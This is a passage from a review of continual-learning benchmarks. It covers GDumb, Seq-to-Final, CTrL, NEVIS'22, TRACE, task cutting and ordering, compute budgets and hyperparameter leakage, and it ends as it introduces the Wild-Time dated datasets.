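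Many experiments also prevent the model from keeping old data, or let it keep only a little. Van de Ven and Tolias point out that privacy rules can impose such a limit in practice. But a payment company that already keeps its transaction records has no reason to train its detector without them. *NEVIS'22* (Bornschein, Galashov and colleagues, 2022) allows unlimited access to past data, and the only resource it counts is computation, on the grounds that storage is cheap compared with computing and time.

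Researchers have since loosened some of these rules. Van de Ven and Tolias wrote in 2019 that their scenarios did not apply without clear task boundaries, but the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes later work that extends them to streams without those boundaries. Researchers have been slower to drop the rule that tasks share no classes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) lists five settings in which new classes appear, and only the one with blurred boundaries lets a class occur in more than one task.

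### GDumb

Prabhu and colleagues tested how demanding these benchmarks are by running GDumb ("Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner"), a method that makes almost no attempt at continual learning. GDumb keeps a small store with roughly equal numbers of items from each class. When the store is full and an item from an under-represented class arrives, it deletes a random item from the largest class. When asked for predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on only the stored items.

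The table compares GDumb's accuracy with that of the best specialised method in the same setting. The first three rows and the last give accuracy at the end of the stream, and the other two give accuracy averaged over the whole stream.

| Stream | Stored images | GDumb | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, one pass over the data | 500 | 91.9 | 87.9 |
| Split CIFAR-10, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
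| CIFAR-10, blurred task boundaries | 500 | 45.8 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes at first, then one at a time | 1,000 to 2,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | 2,000 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-100, one pass, task identity given | up to 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 |

On Split MNIST, GDumb trained only on a stored sample of fewer than 1% of the 60,000 training images and still beat methods that could learn from all of them. On a benchmark where this can happen, the final score depends mostly on how good the stored sample is. It does not measure whether a model accumulated knowledge from the rest of the stream, which is the goal of continual learning.

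Some of GDumb's lead may have other causes. In the one-pass settings, the specialised methods could use each image for only one update unless they had stored it, whereas GDumb trained on its stored images many times. Prabhu and colleagues also trained GDumb with CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, on every dataset except MNIST. They overstate its lead on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, where they write that GDumb with 9,000 stored images beat all ten rivals by at least seven points. In their results, PackNet, which stores no images, is only 1.3 points behind.

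When CIFAR-100 arrives in 20 tasks, GDumb has only about 20 images per class to learn from by the end. Its final accuracy in the table is 24%, about half the 47% of BiC, a method that uses replay and corrects the model's bias towards recent classes. On that stream, learning from data that one cannot keep clearly helps. When the same dataset instead starts with 50 classes and adds one at a time, GDumb beats BiC by 11 points. The way the dataset is split into tasks can thus be enough to decide which method looks better.

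GDumb is a useful minimum standard for a team that retrains on a schedule. It retrains a model from scratch on very little data, and a continual update that scores below it is not worth the added complexity. Prabhu and colleagues report that GDumb trained in 60 seconds, compared with 449 for A-GEM, an efficient replay method. The 60 seconds covers only one training run, and a monthly schedule would need a new run for every version.

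### Sequences of known shifts

Permuted and Split streams repeat one kind of change. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) provides six changes that researchers can combine. Three alter the images by adding noise, rotating them 30 degrees or tinting them red. A fourth swaps labels, so that every picture of a plane is labeled a truck. The last two depend on the class. One rotates images clockwise in some classes and anticlockwise in others. The other adds new members to a class, as when "vehicle" starts with bicycles and motorcycles and later includes buses and trains.

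In the main experiments, a model is trained on 20,000 images from four successive periods, with only 4,000 from the last. The benchmark scores only the final version of the model, on held-out images from the last period. This is a same-period score, the bottom-right cell of the evaluation matrix. It suits a hospital that has little recent data and wants the best model for present conditions. It does not measure performance on earlier periods or, like any same-period score, on the period that follows. The setup also assumes that the boundaries between periods fall exactly where the shifts occur and that no shift reverses, which rules out seasonal patterns.

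Two of the sequences end with the same kind of images and labels, but the changes come in a different order. In one, the labels change in the third period and the images rotate in the fourth, while in the other, the images rotate early and the labels change last.

| Training method | Labels change in period 3 | Labels change in period 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last period's 4,000 images only | 54% | 54% |
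| All periods pooled | 51% | 19% |
| Earlier periods, then fine-tuning on the last | 58% | 61% |
| Same, but output layer first | 58% | 64% |
| 20,000 images from the last period | 66% | 66% |

When the labels change last, four-fifths of the pooled data have outdated labels, and retraining from scratch on all of it produces a far worse model than discarding the older data. Fine-tuning, a form of continual update, benefits from that older data. The marketplace's outdated gift-card records would cause similar but smaller harm.

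Ji and colleagues compared 16 methods, including seven that use the order of the periods, for example by updating the model one period at a time. On each of the five synthetic sequences, the best of these seven was within two points of the best method that pooled the earlier periods and then adapted to the last. The spread they found between network designs was also about two points. If only the latest period counts, the results on these sequences give no reason to prefer a chain of updates to one large training run followed by fine-tuning.

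### Sequences that isolate kinds of transfer

Learning earlier tasks can also make a new one easier to learn, which researchers call forward transfer. Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, argue that the usual task streams cannot measure it because nobody controls how closely the tasks are related. They built a network that can reuse blocks from earlier tasks. On Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100 it reused none, because each task was distinct and had plenty of its own data.

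The CTrL benchmark has five short streams of five or six tasks from seven image datasets, plus a long stream of 100 tasks. In four of the short streams, the last task is a variant of the first and the tasks in between are unrelated. In the fifth, no two tasks are related. CTrL measures transfer as a model's accuracy on the last task after learning the whole stream, minus the accuracy of a model that learned only the last task.

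| Method | Same task, less data | Same task, more data | Inputs changed | Labels changed | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer per task | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| New input layer per task | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| EWC | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Modular network | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

A network that replaces only its output layer does well when the labels change and badly when the inputs do. Replacing only the input layer has the opposite effect. EWC transfers well where the old task is useful, but protecting old weights makes it too rigid for an unrelated task or one with much more data. An average over a mixed stream would have hidden these differences. The modular network avoided harmful transfer but gained nothing when the inputs changed, because it could not replace its first block alone. On the stream of 100 tasks,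 it was 18 percentage points more accurate than separate networks trained from scratch and used less than half the memory.

CTrL also avoids a common form of temporal leakage, the use of information from later periods to prepare an earlier version. Researchers commonly chose settings such as the learning rate by running through the entire stream several times and keeping the ones that worked best. Veniat and colleagues instead tuned on each task's own validation data as it arrived and ran through the stream only once. They made an exception for EWC, which should have improved its results.

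*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021) is a control benchmark that focuses on transfer. A model controls a simulated robot arm and learns ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and placing an object on a shelf, then goes through the same ten again. In every task the arm is the same, 12 numbers describe the scene and four describe each action. The model has a separate output head for each task and trains for a million steps on each.

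Wołczyk and colleagues scored forward transfer by comparing learning curves. If a robot trained from scratch succeeds 50% of the time on average during its million steps, and one with earlier experience succeeds 60% of the time, the score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They also measured transfer between every pair of tasks and calculated from the results that a method that always started from the most helpful earlier task would average 0.46 over the 20 tasks. Existing methods limited forgetting fairly well but struggled to beat simple baselines on transfer. The researchers attributed the weak transfer to the loss of plasticity that comes with common protections against forgetting.

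Describing the scene with 12 numbers reduces the computation the benchmark needs, but as a result the robot cannot identify its task from its observations. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses eight scenarios from the video game Doom that differ in both appearance and objective, and the agent sees images of its surroundings.

### Large collections of different tasks

The choice of tasks for a benchmark can favour a method, so Bornschein and colleagues drew theirs from the history of computer-vision research. They sampled up to 90 papers a year from conferences and workshops between 1989 and 2021, kept the image-classification tasks with public data and sorted them by publication date. The resulting stream, NEVIS'22, has 106 tasks and about 8 million images, with subjects from handwriting to chest X-rays of Covid patients.

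Researchers may tune a method on the 79 tasks from the first 27 years and must then run it once through the whole stream. The score consists of the average error on the 27 tasks of the last three years and the total computation, including the search for good settings on each task. All the methods that Bornschein and colleagues tried keep a separate network for each task, so learning a new task cannot worsen performance on earlier ones, and the comparison measures only how well and with how little computation the methods learn new tasks.

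Starting each network from the one for the most closely related earlier task lowered the error by about five points compared with starting from scratch. Starting from the most recent task, regardless of how related it was, worked significantly less well. Bornschein and colleagues repeated the comparison on Split-ImageNet, which consists of 100 ten-class tasks drawn from one large photograph collection. Starting from the most recent task worked best there because all the tasks are alike. A team that chose its update method using Split-ImageNet would therefore have chosen the wrong one for a varied stream.

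The results also suggest that NEVIS'22 is less a test of accumulated experience than its length implies. No method increased its advantage over training from scratch in the second half of the stream. Leaving the ImageNet collection out of the first 79 tasks raised the error from 27.6% to 30.3%, while leaving out all the smaller datasets slightly lowered it, to 27.0%. Most of what the methods carried forward seems to have come from a few large datasets. The order of publication itself mattered little. With the simplest fine-tuning method, randomly shuffling all the tasks lowered the average error only from 26.0% to 25.3%, because large datasets tended to come earlier in the shuffled order. The publication dates reflect what researchers found interesting, and the images within each dataset do not change over time.

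*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight tasks into a stream for language models. They include answering science questions, judging whether central-bank statements favour higher or lower interest rates, summarising council meetings, simplifying German news, completing Python code and doing arithmetic. The tasks share a text format and have 5,000 training examples each. The main score is average performance across all tasks at the end of the stream, and backward transfer measures how much performance on each task has changed since the model learned it. *TRACE* also measures changes in general ability, instruction following and safety, which matter because a language model can already do a great deal before the stream begins.

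The table gives three of their five models. The figures in brackets are backward transfer.

| Model | Six examples in the prompt, no training | Continual update | Continual update with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 38.9 | 48.7 (−8.3) | 55.5 (+2.6) |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 41.9 | 49.9 (−7.0) | 56.6 (+0.4) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 44.6 | 43.4 (−15.4) | 51.7 (+1.1) |

For Baichuan2, training on the whole stream without replay worked slightly worse than putting six examples in the prompt. Replaying 10% of the old data, together with some general instruction data, removed the forgetting in every model. The printed formula understates forgetting because it adds up the changes on seven earlier tasks but divides by eight. A reported −8.3 therefore means an average loss of 9.5 points per earlier task.

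Performance fell more on tasks outside the stream. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 28.8% to 2%. Some of this drop may have come from the model learning to answer without showing its working, rather than from lost knowledge, because the training answers in both arithmetic tasks are bare numbers. Wang and colleagues found that training on worked reasoning preserved more of the models' abilities. However, the 7B model's score on multilingual questions rose from 23 to 33.

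Papers still use TRACE, but not always in the same form. The original has 2,000 test items per task, but *SAE-FD* (2026) describes a version with 500, which doubles the sampling error. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) runs the tasks in two orders with added reasoning steps. Scores from these papers are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues rejected older benchmarks because language models had already been trained on their data, and chose datasets that most models had not been trained on. After three years in public, TRACE's datasets may now have the same problem.

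### When old tasks return

The value of retaining old knowledge depends on how often old cases return, and in most assembled streams they never do. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) instead trained networks on long sequences in which the same data returned from time to time. Even with ordinary training and no protection against forgetting, overall accuracy improved as the sequence went on. Each update still caused some forgetting, but the networks retained enough between repetitions to keep improving.

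A short stream without repeats would have shown only the losses. Such a stream can therefore make special protection look essential for a fraud detector even when stolen-card fraud appears in its data every month.

The larger suites contain a few repeats. Nine datasets occur twice in NEVIS'22, and Bornschein and colleagues measured how much faster a model learned them the second time. Methods that started from a related earlier network learned faster on average, and their score for this speed-up came close to its maximum of 1 on MNIST. A model that started from the most recent task learned one dataset of scenes more slowly the second time. In Continual World, earlier training on a task sometimes helped surprisingly little when the task was repeated. Wołczyk and colleagues traced this mainly to emptying the robot's store of recent experience whenever a new task begins, which a deployed system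 would not have to do.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Permuted and Split streams date from a time when researchers usually started with an untrained network. Many teams now start with a model pretrained on a huge general dataset. Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Learning Representations at Scale*, found that pretrained models gave leading results on streams from Split CIFAR-100 to Split ImageNet, and that freezing the pretrained layers was almost as good as continuing to train them. Such streams are therefore of little use for comparing ways of updating those layers.

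*Random Representations for Continual Learning*, a summary by the research group Precog, reports a similar result for streams where methods may not store old examples. Training only a simple linear classifier on top of a pretrained model beat most of the specialised ways of tuning the model. The underlying paper, *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), also reports that fixed random transformations of the raw pixels consistently worked better than the features that networks had learned from the stream.

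The stream in NEVIS'22 is more varied, which leaves more to learn. A network pretrained on very large outside datasets had a much lower error than one trained only on the stream, and the error fell further when the starting point for each task was chosen from the pretrained network and the networks for earlier tasks. But pretraining gave almost no advantage on the Covid X-rays at the end of the stream, which looked unlike anything in the pretraining data. The pretrained network's lower error was also less impressive once Bornschein and colleagues counted the computation used for pretraining. A benchmark should therefore include a frozen pretrained model as a baseline, and some tasks on which that baseline does badly.

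### What control makes possible

Even the richer suites leave out much of the marketplace's update cycle. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, researchers often assume enough labelled training data for every task. None of the suites above delays labels by weeks, as happens in fraud detection. The survey also lists complications that researchers have added in separate studies, including noisy labels, very unequal class sizes and classes that nobody has named yet. These complications tend to occur together in deployed systems.

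Assembled streams help identify the causes of failures because they allow complications to be studied separately. Suppose that the marketplace opens in Brazil, launches its gift-card scheme and meets a new fraud ring in the same quarter, and that the next version of its detector does badly. The marketplace can't tell from its records which event was responsible, because each happened only once and they happened together. In Seq-to-Final, moving the label change to the last period cut the accuracy of pooled training from 51% to 19%. The final data stayed the same, so the drop must have come from the change in the history. CTrL also separates complications, so a failure can be attributed to changed inputs or changed labels.

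This is a good defence of using the streams as diagnostic tools, but not of using them to predict which method will work best in deployment. That depends on how common and how large each kind of shift is, and the experimenter chose those amounts. Ji and colleagues checked their conclusions on a real sequence of American school yearbook portraits from eight decades, where the task is to classify the sitter's gender. The main finding held, since the best method that uses the sequence reached 94% and the best that ignores it reached 93%. But three methods that jointly train linked models for all periods, which had been close to the others on most of the synthetic sequences, reached only 65% to 68% on the portraits, well below the 82% from training on the last period alone.

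## Experiments that keep the learner fixed and change the benchmark

Some methods that did well on Ji and colleagues' synthetic sequences did badly on their yearbook portraits, but the two kinds of stream differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why. A more controlled experiment keeps the data and the learning methods fixed and changes one rule of the benchmark, such as where one task ends and the next begins. If the ranking of methods then changes, the ranking depends on that rule as well as on the methods.

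### Where to cut the stream

Payments and network traffic arrive continuously, so somebody has to choose the task cut, which divides the stream into tasks or periods. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice. They used 40 weeks of traffic at a Czech internet provider, from the 100 addresses with the densest records. A forecasting network reads two days of records and predicts the average connection duration in the next ten minutes. They cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks respectively, and trained the network with four methods.

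Each cell in the table gives the results for 9, 30 and 44 days, in that order. Errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000. Forgetting is the final error on a task minus the lowest error the network had reached on it before the last task, so lower is better. Backward transfer is how much the error on earlier tasks fell from just after the network learned them to the end of the stream, so higher is better.

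| Method | Error | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual update, no protection | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 |
| Replay | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 |

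The ranking of the methods changes with task length. EWC has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Replay has the best backward transfer at the two shorter task lengths but worsens performance on old tasks at the longest. Learning without Forgetting is the most consistent, with the lowest error at two task lengths and the second lowest at the third.

Some of these changes may be noise. With 9-day tasks, the two best methods differ by only 0.01, and Filat and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs. The 44-day result is more convincing because EWC and Learning without Forgetting lead the other two methods by more than three points.

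Error levels are harder to compare across cuts than rankings are. Each task has its own test data, so a new cut changes the test data. It also changes the scale of the errors, because the researchers divide the target by the largest value in each task's training data. The near-tripling of errors between 30 and 44 days therefore reflects different test data and a different scale as well as a harder learning problem.

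### Small moves of a boundary

Filat and colleagues also wanted to identify unreliable cuts before training anything. They describe a cut by two sets of distances between the tasks' data. The plasticity profile contains the distances between consecutive tasks, which indicate how much a model must adapt at each step. The stability profile contains the distances between tasks further apart, which indicate whether old patterns return. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of values would have to move to match the other.

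To measure sensitivity, they move every boundary at random by up to a day, recompute both profiles and average how much the profiles change. If *D*<sub>pl</sub> and *D*<sub>st</sub> are the changes in the two profiles, the combined change is √(½*D*<sub>pl</sub>² + ½*D*<sub>st</sub>²).

A cut is sensitive to the exact position of a boundary near an abrupt change. Suppose that an attack of small payments lowers the marketplace's average payment from $50 to $20 overnight. If a period boundary falls on that night, the plasticity profile contains one jump of $30. If the change comes in the middle of a period, the profile contains two jumps of $15, and the same payments require two moderate adaptations instead of one large one. Shifting the boundary less has a smaller effect. With 9-day periods, placing it a day late reduces the jump from $30 to about $27.

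On the traffic data, average sensitivity was 0.12 for the 9-day cut, 0.08 for the 30-day cut and 0.06 for the 44-day cut. Part of this trend arises because a day is a much larger share of a short task. In the payment example, a boundary that is a day late reduces the jump by $3 with 9-day periods and by about 70 cents with 44-day periods.

The measure also did not predict the unusual results. The 44-day cut was the least sensitive, yet it produced the highest errors and the widest gaps between methods. The 30-day and 44-day cuts had the most similar profiles of any pair, but their errors differed the most. These results do not support Filat and colleagues' claim that structural variation predicts how much evaluations vary. They report no training runs with the moved boundaries, which would have tested the claim directly.

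### A cut can cause forgetting without any shift

Splitting a data stream into parts usually separates data that differ and also prevents the model from going back to earlier data. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, isolated the second effect by dividing image datasets into ten parts with the same mix of classes, so that the data did not shift from one part to the next. They trained a network on one part at a time with DER++, a replay method that also stores the model's old outputs.

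On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.7% when the network could use all the data at once, 63.4% when the data came in ten parts with the same distribution, and 53.0% when it came in ten tasks with different classes. Half of the drop from 73.7% to 53.0% therefore occurred without any distribution shift. On Tiny ImageNet, the share was 47%. When the parts had the same distribution, specialised methods did no better than plain training, except for replay methods when the parts were so small that the stored examples added noticeably to the training data.

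A payment company that keeps its records can avoid this half of the loss by training on several months together. A benchmark that forbids access to earlier months would impose that loss on every method, and a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of changes in fraud.

### Stream, cut, access and learner

Nobody knows exactly how the process that generates real network traffic changes over time. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) built a data stream whose drift they could control. A small network, the teacher, turns ten random numbers into two outputs, and a larger network, the student, learns to reproduce them. The teacher's 1,474 weights move along a smooth path, so the correct outputs shift gradually. The researchers pick 5, 10 or 50 points along the path and treat the teacher at each point as a task. The student gets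 10,000 examples in total, however many tasks there are, and makes ten passes over each task's data.

Korte and colleagues measured the student's error on every task at the end of the stream. When they divided the path more finely, the student did worse on tasks unlike the last one and better on tasks that resembled it, even early ones. Reversing the task order also reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling the tasks removed any relation between a task's position on the path and how well the student retained it. A longer path made the teacher's successive states less alike and raised the final error on all tasks.

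The result for finer cuts is confounded, because the number of tasks also determines which data the student gets. With five tasks, the student gets data from the teacher at only five points. Changing the number of tasks is therefore more like changing how often a team collects data than like what Filat and colleagues did, which was to redraw boundaries in a fixed set of records.

From these experiments and earlier work, Korte and colleagues argue that a score belongs jointly to four things:

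outcome = *f*(stream, cut, access; learner)

Access covers what the learner may see, such as old data or the identity of the current task. The learner's current state depends on its starting state and everything it has had access to so far. A claim such as "replay beats EWC" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stream, the cut and the access rules.

If a learner never uses the boundaries, the formula predicts that moving them after training will leave its answers unchanged but change its forgetting and transfer, which are averages over tasks. For the invented fraud detector with four periods, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives a loss of 9.7 points. If periods 1 and 2 are merged into one task and periods 3 and 4 into another, only M2 and M4 are compared. M2 gets 88.5% of the first half right and M4 gets 78%, so forgetting is 10.5 points.

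Dividing the benchmark at different points also changes the training for EWC and Learning without Forgetting. At each boundary, EWC calculates which weights to protect, and Learning without Forgetting records the old model's behaviour. A team that retrains on a schedule has a good reason to divide its benchmark at the release dates, because that is when the version in service changes.

Korte and colleagues also reviewed 14 benchmarks to see how much of this their designers specify. All 14 determine whether the model receives task identities and boundaries, though not always explicitly. Few specify much about how varied or similar the tasks are. Only LIBERO, a set of robot tasks, specifies which factors vary within its tasks, but not by how much. Published versions of Split CIFAR-100 have from 2 to 50 classes per task, and researchers often group the classes at random for each run, so two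 papers that report results on it may have used different sequences. Continual World has figures for how much each task helps another, but they depend on the robot-control model that produced them. None of the 14 varies the speed of change separately from the way experience is spread over time, so a failure cannot be traced to either one.

### The order of tasks

In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network on four tasks in every possible order to measure how much order matters. The tasks were to forecast the movements of road users at urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. Running each of the 24 orders three times with each of four training methods took 288 runs.

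Task order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in error on the newest task. The choice of first task accounted for 90% to 99% of this effect, because the smallest task had too little data for an untrained network to learn it. After the first task, order mattered about as much as random variation between runs. The four methods had exactly opposite rankings under two orders that differed only in their last two tasks, and Li and colleagues traced both rankings to random differences on the first task.

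The first task also has a large influence on backward transfer as they define it. They compute the score after each later task and average the results. The first task is the only old one after the second task, one of two after the third and one of three after the fourth, so its weight in the starting point for the comparison is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18, or 61%. A method that learns the first task badly has plenty of room to improve on it later and can therefore achieve excellent backward transfer.

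A deployed fraud detector starts each year already trained, so a benchmark for it should either begin with a trained version or leave the first period out of its averages.

In other experiments, the distance between similar tasks in the sequence also matters. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) describes a sequence of two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones, in which forgetting grew as the similar tasks moved further apart. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) analyses a simple mathematical model in which similarity between two tasks affects the error differently when they are neighbours than when they are far apart. Finding the best order requires data from all the tasks in advance. A fraud team cannot choose the order, since criminals decide when a new type of fraud appears. Shuffled orders help the team check that a result does not depend on one favourable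 order, but the recorded order is the realistic test.

### A limit on computation

Many benchmarks limit how much old data a method may store but not how much computation it may use. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) instead let every method keep all past data and gave each the same amount of computation per step of the stream. As with NEVIS'22, the reason is cost. Storing all of Lin and colleagues' benchmark of dated photographs costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100.

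One of the datasets adds 1,000 new classes of photographs to 1,000 that the network has already learned, and another contains photographs of landmarks in the order in which people uploaded them. The baseline, simple replay, draws training examples from all the stored data, with equal numbers per class, and runs for 400 training iterations per step on the first dataset and 100 on the landmarks.

Other methods need more computation, so they get fewer iterations. Distillation also trains the new model to match the old model's outputs, as Learning without Forgetting does. This requires running the old model too, so distillation gets two-thirds as many iterations. Methods that first work out which stored examples would be most useful get half as many.

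Under these rules, no specialised method consistently beat simple replay. The best distillation method scored about a point below replay on the two versions of the first dataset (54.9% against 55.9%, and 64.0% against 64.9%) and about nine points below it on the landmarks (26.4% against 35.7%). Choosing examples by a computationally intensive clustering method was significantly worse than drawing them at random. Corrections to the output layer such as BiC add almost no computation, so they kept their full number of iterations, but they brought no consistent gain.

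On the landmarks, distillation finished 11.4 points behind simple replay with 40 iterations per step but only 3.9 behind with 400. Distillation might catch up with a still larger budget, so the finding applies to teams that are short of computing time. It does not depend much on how many steps the data is divided into, since Prabhu and colleagues found the same ranking with 50 and 200 steps when they kept total computation constant.

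This standard also disqualifies GDumb, the train-from-scratch baseline that Prabhu had proposed three years earlier. The later paper calls it "degenerate but well-performing".

### Repeated passes, memory and the grouping of classes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, put well-known methods into one software library and changed three more rules.

First, they allowed only one pass over the data, in batches of ten images. The accuracy of methods that start from an untrained network fell sharply. BiC, which scored 47% on CIFAR-100 in the GDumb comparison, reached only 6%, less than the 9% of Learning without Forgetting, which stores no images. Methods that start from a pretrained network did far better. RanPAC, which adds a fixed random transformation and a simple classifier to a pretrained network, reached 88%. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to networks that never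 learned the images properly, so it is poor evidence about forgetting. A single pass is a reasonable restriction for a robot that cannot store what it sees, but a company with a database of payments can train on the same data repeatedly.

Second, they counted all the extra memory a method uses in megabytes, including stored images, copies of old models and added weights. L2P stores no old images and learns prompts, small extra inputs that steer a frozen pretrained network, yet it used over 440 megabytes. CODA-Prompt was more accurate with less than 4% of that. Among methods that do store images, iCaRL reached 91% on CIFAR-10 with 100 megabytes, while WA reached 82% with nearly as much.

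Because this count leaves out the main network, it favours methods that rely on a large pretrained one. L2P's storage use would matter on a phone but hardly at all on the marketplace's servers, since 440 megabytes costs less than a cent a month at the storage price that Prabhu and colleagues quote.

Third, they regrouped the classes. Their stream combines five image datasets, which contain everyday objects, handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and printed letters. In one version, each task is a single dataset. In the other, they pool all the classes and assign them to tasks at random, so a task might contain dogs, shirts and the digit 7. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

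| Method | One dataset per task | Classes mixed at random | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC (frozen network, random transformation) | 87.1 | 58.0 | −29.1 |
| InfLoRA (small added weights) | 83.7 | 57.1 | −26.5 |
| DualPrompt (learned prompts) | 73.5 | 52.8 | −20.7 |
| ER-ACE (replay) | 85.9 | 82.7 | −3.2 |
| iCaRL (replay) | 81.2 | 81.8 | +0.6 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL (several expert modules) | 52.9 | 76.8 | +23.8 |

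RanPAC drops from second to eleventh among all the methods, while iCaRL, a replay method from 2017, rises from eighth to second. Li and colleagues suggest that methods such as DualPrompt learn one adjustment per task, which works when the classes in a task have something in common but poorly when they do not. MoE-Adapter4CL, by contrast, can send unrelated classes to different modules. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately.

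New work for a deployed model can arrive in either grouping. A marketplace might add one new type of fraud in a month, or three unrelated types because three investigations finished together. Designers who do not know which grouping to expect should test both, since a 29-point difference is larger than most differences between methods.

### Choosing settings with the whole stream in view

Veniat and colleagues avoided temporal leakage in CTrL by not tuning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, on the whole stream. The usual practice is still to tune on the whole stream and report the best settings' score on that same stream. Engineers cannot do this for a deployed system, because they have to choose the settings before the later tasks exist.

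*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) proposed choosing the settings on a separate set of tasks, and *A continual learning survey* (2019) warned that tuning on data from all tasks can give overoptimistic results. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) lists studies that still chose settings directly on the test data.

Cha and Cho tune each method on one stream of tasks and evaluate it on another. Both streams have the same number of tasks and classes per task, but their images come from different datasets or from different classes of one dataset. For each method, they try 30 random combinations of settings on the first stream, each with five class orders, and then apply the best combination unchanged to the second. They ran more than 8,000 experiments in all.

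On the first stream, newer methods did better than older ones, roughly matching published results. On the second, three of the newest methods (FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO) did worse than older ones such as WA and PODNet, and BEEF's training sometimes failed completely. DER, an older method that enlarges the network for each task and is unrelated to DER++, stayed ahead in most comparisons. Among methods with a pretrained network, EASE matched RanPAC on the tuning stream but often did worse on new streams.

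These results suggest that the newest methods' reported advantage came partly from tuning their settings to one sequence. However, the comparison changes both the images and the source of the settings, so the new classes themselves could explain some of the reordering.

Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) got a more reassuring result in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*. They tuned five replay methods either on the first task alone or on the whole stream. Tuning on only the first task lowered average accuracy by less than one point, both on standard streams and on streams with tasks of unequal size. Their tables give the same iCaRL results for CORe50 and CIFAR-100, evidently by mistake, but one duplicated entry among five methods and four datasets can hardly change that average.

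Some losses were larger than the average. On CORe50, DER++ scored 46.1% with first-task tuning and 51.9% with whole-stream tuning. It also had the most combinations of settings to choose from, 90 compared with 10 for the simplest methods. Lee and colleagues warn that first-task tuning will fail when the first task is a poor guide to the rest, though this did not happen on their benchmarks.

The two findings are compatible. In a Split stream, the first task resembles the later ones, so seeing the later ones adds little information. Cha and Cho test whether settings and rankings hold on different data, and for the newest methods they often do not. Tuning on limited data may also work less well on longer streams. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) allowed tuning on only a small percentage of an experiment's data. Under this limit,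 agents that learn by trial and error generally performed poorly, while several techniques for preserving plasticity did surprisingly well.

Cha and Cho's two-stream design also provides the most direct evidence of whether results hold on other streams. DER usually kept its lead when the second stream came from a different dataset, although FOSTER overtook it in one such test. RanPAC was the best pretrained method in most tests but became unstable on several unfamiliar datasets, and it also did badly when *LibContinual* mixed the classes. A ranking that holds across such changes deserves more trust than one from a single stream. However, these are all image streams, and Filat and colleagues' traffic comes from one provider, so the effect sizes and winning methods may not hold for fraud detection.

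A team that retrains on a schedule can avoid this leakage more easily than a continual learner that discards its data. Before the update in month 13, the marketplace can replay months 1 to 12, using only the labels that have arrived by then, and choose its settings from the results. It can do the same before every later update. The benchmark's rules also have to be set without future data. A researcher who tries tasks of 9, 30 and 44 days and publishes results for the length at which a new method wins has tuned on the future, even if every learning rate was chosen using only past data.

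## Benchmarks that replay dated records in order

Dated archives contain real changes, so researchers do not have to design how large the shifts are or how they combine. They can sort photographs, headlines or payments by date, train a model on the records up to a certain day and test it on later ones. The model is then in nearly the same position as one released on that day.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

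*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five dated datasets with six prediction tasks and tests 13 training methods on them. Its main evaluation splits each dataset at one date, training models on the earlier records and testing them on the later ones. A set of American yearbook portraits is split at 1970, so a model trained only on the clothes and hairstyles of 1930 to 1970 has to classify portraits from as late as 2013.

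The table gives accuracy in percent, except for deaths in hospital, where it gives the chance that the model rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Ordinary training pools all the earlier records, while the continual update trains on them in date order without any method to reduce forgetting.

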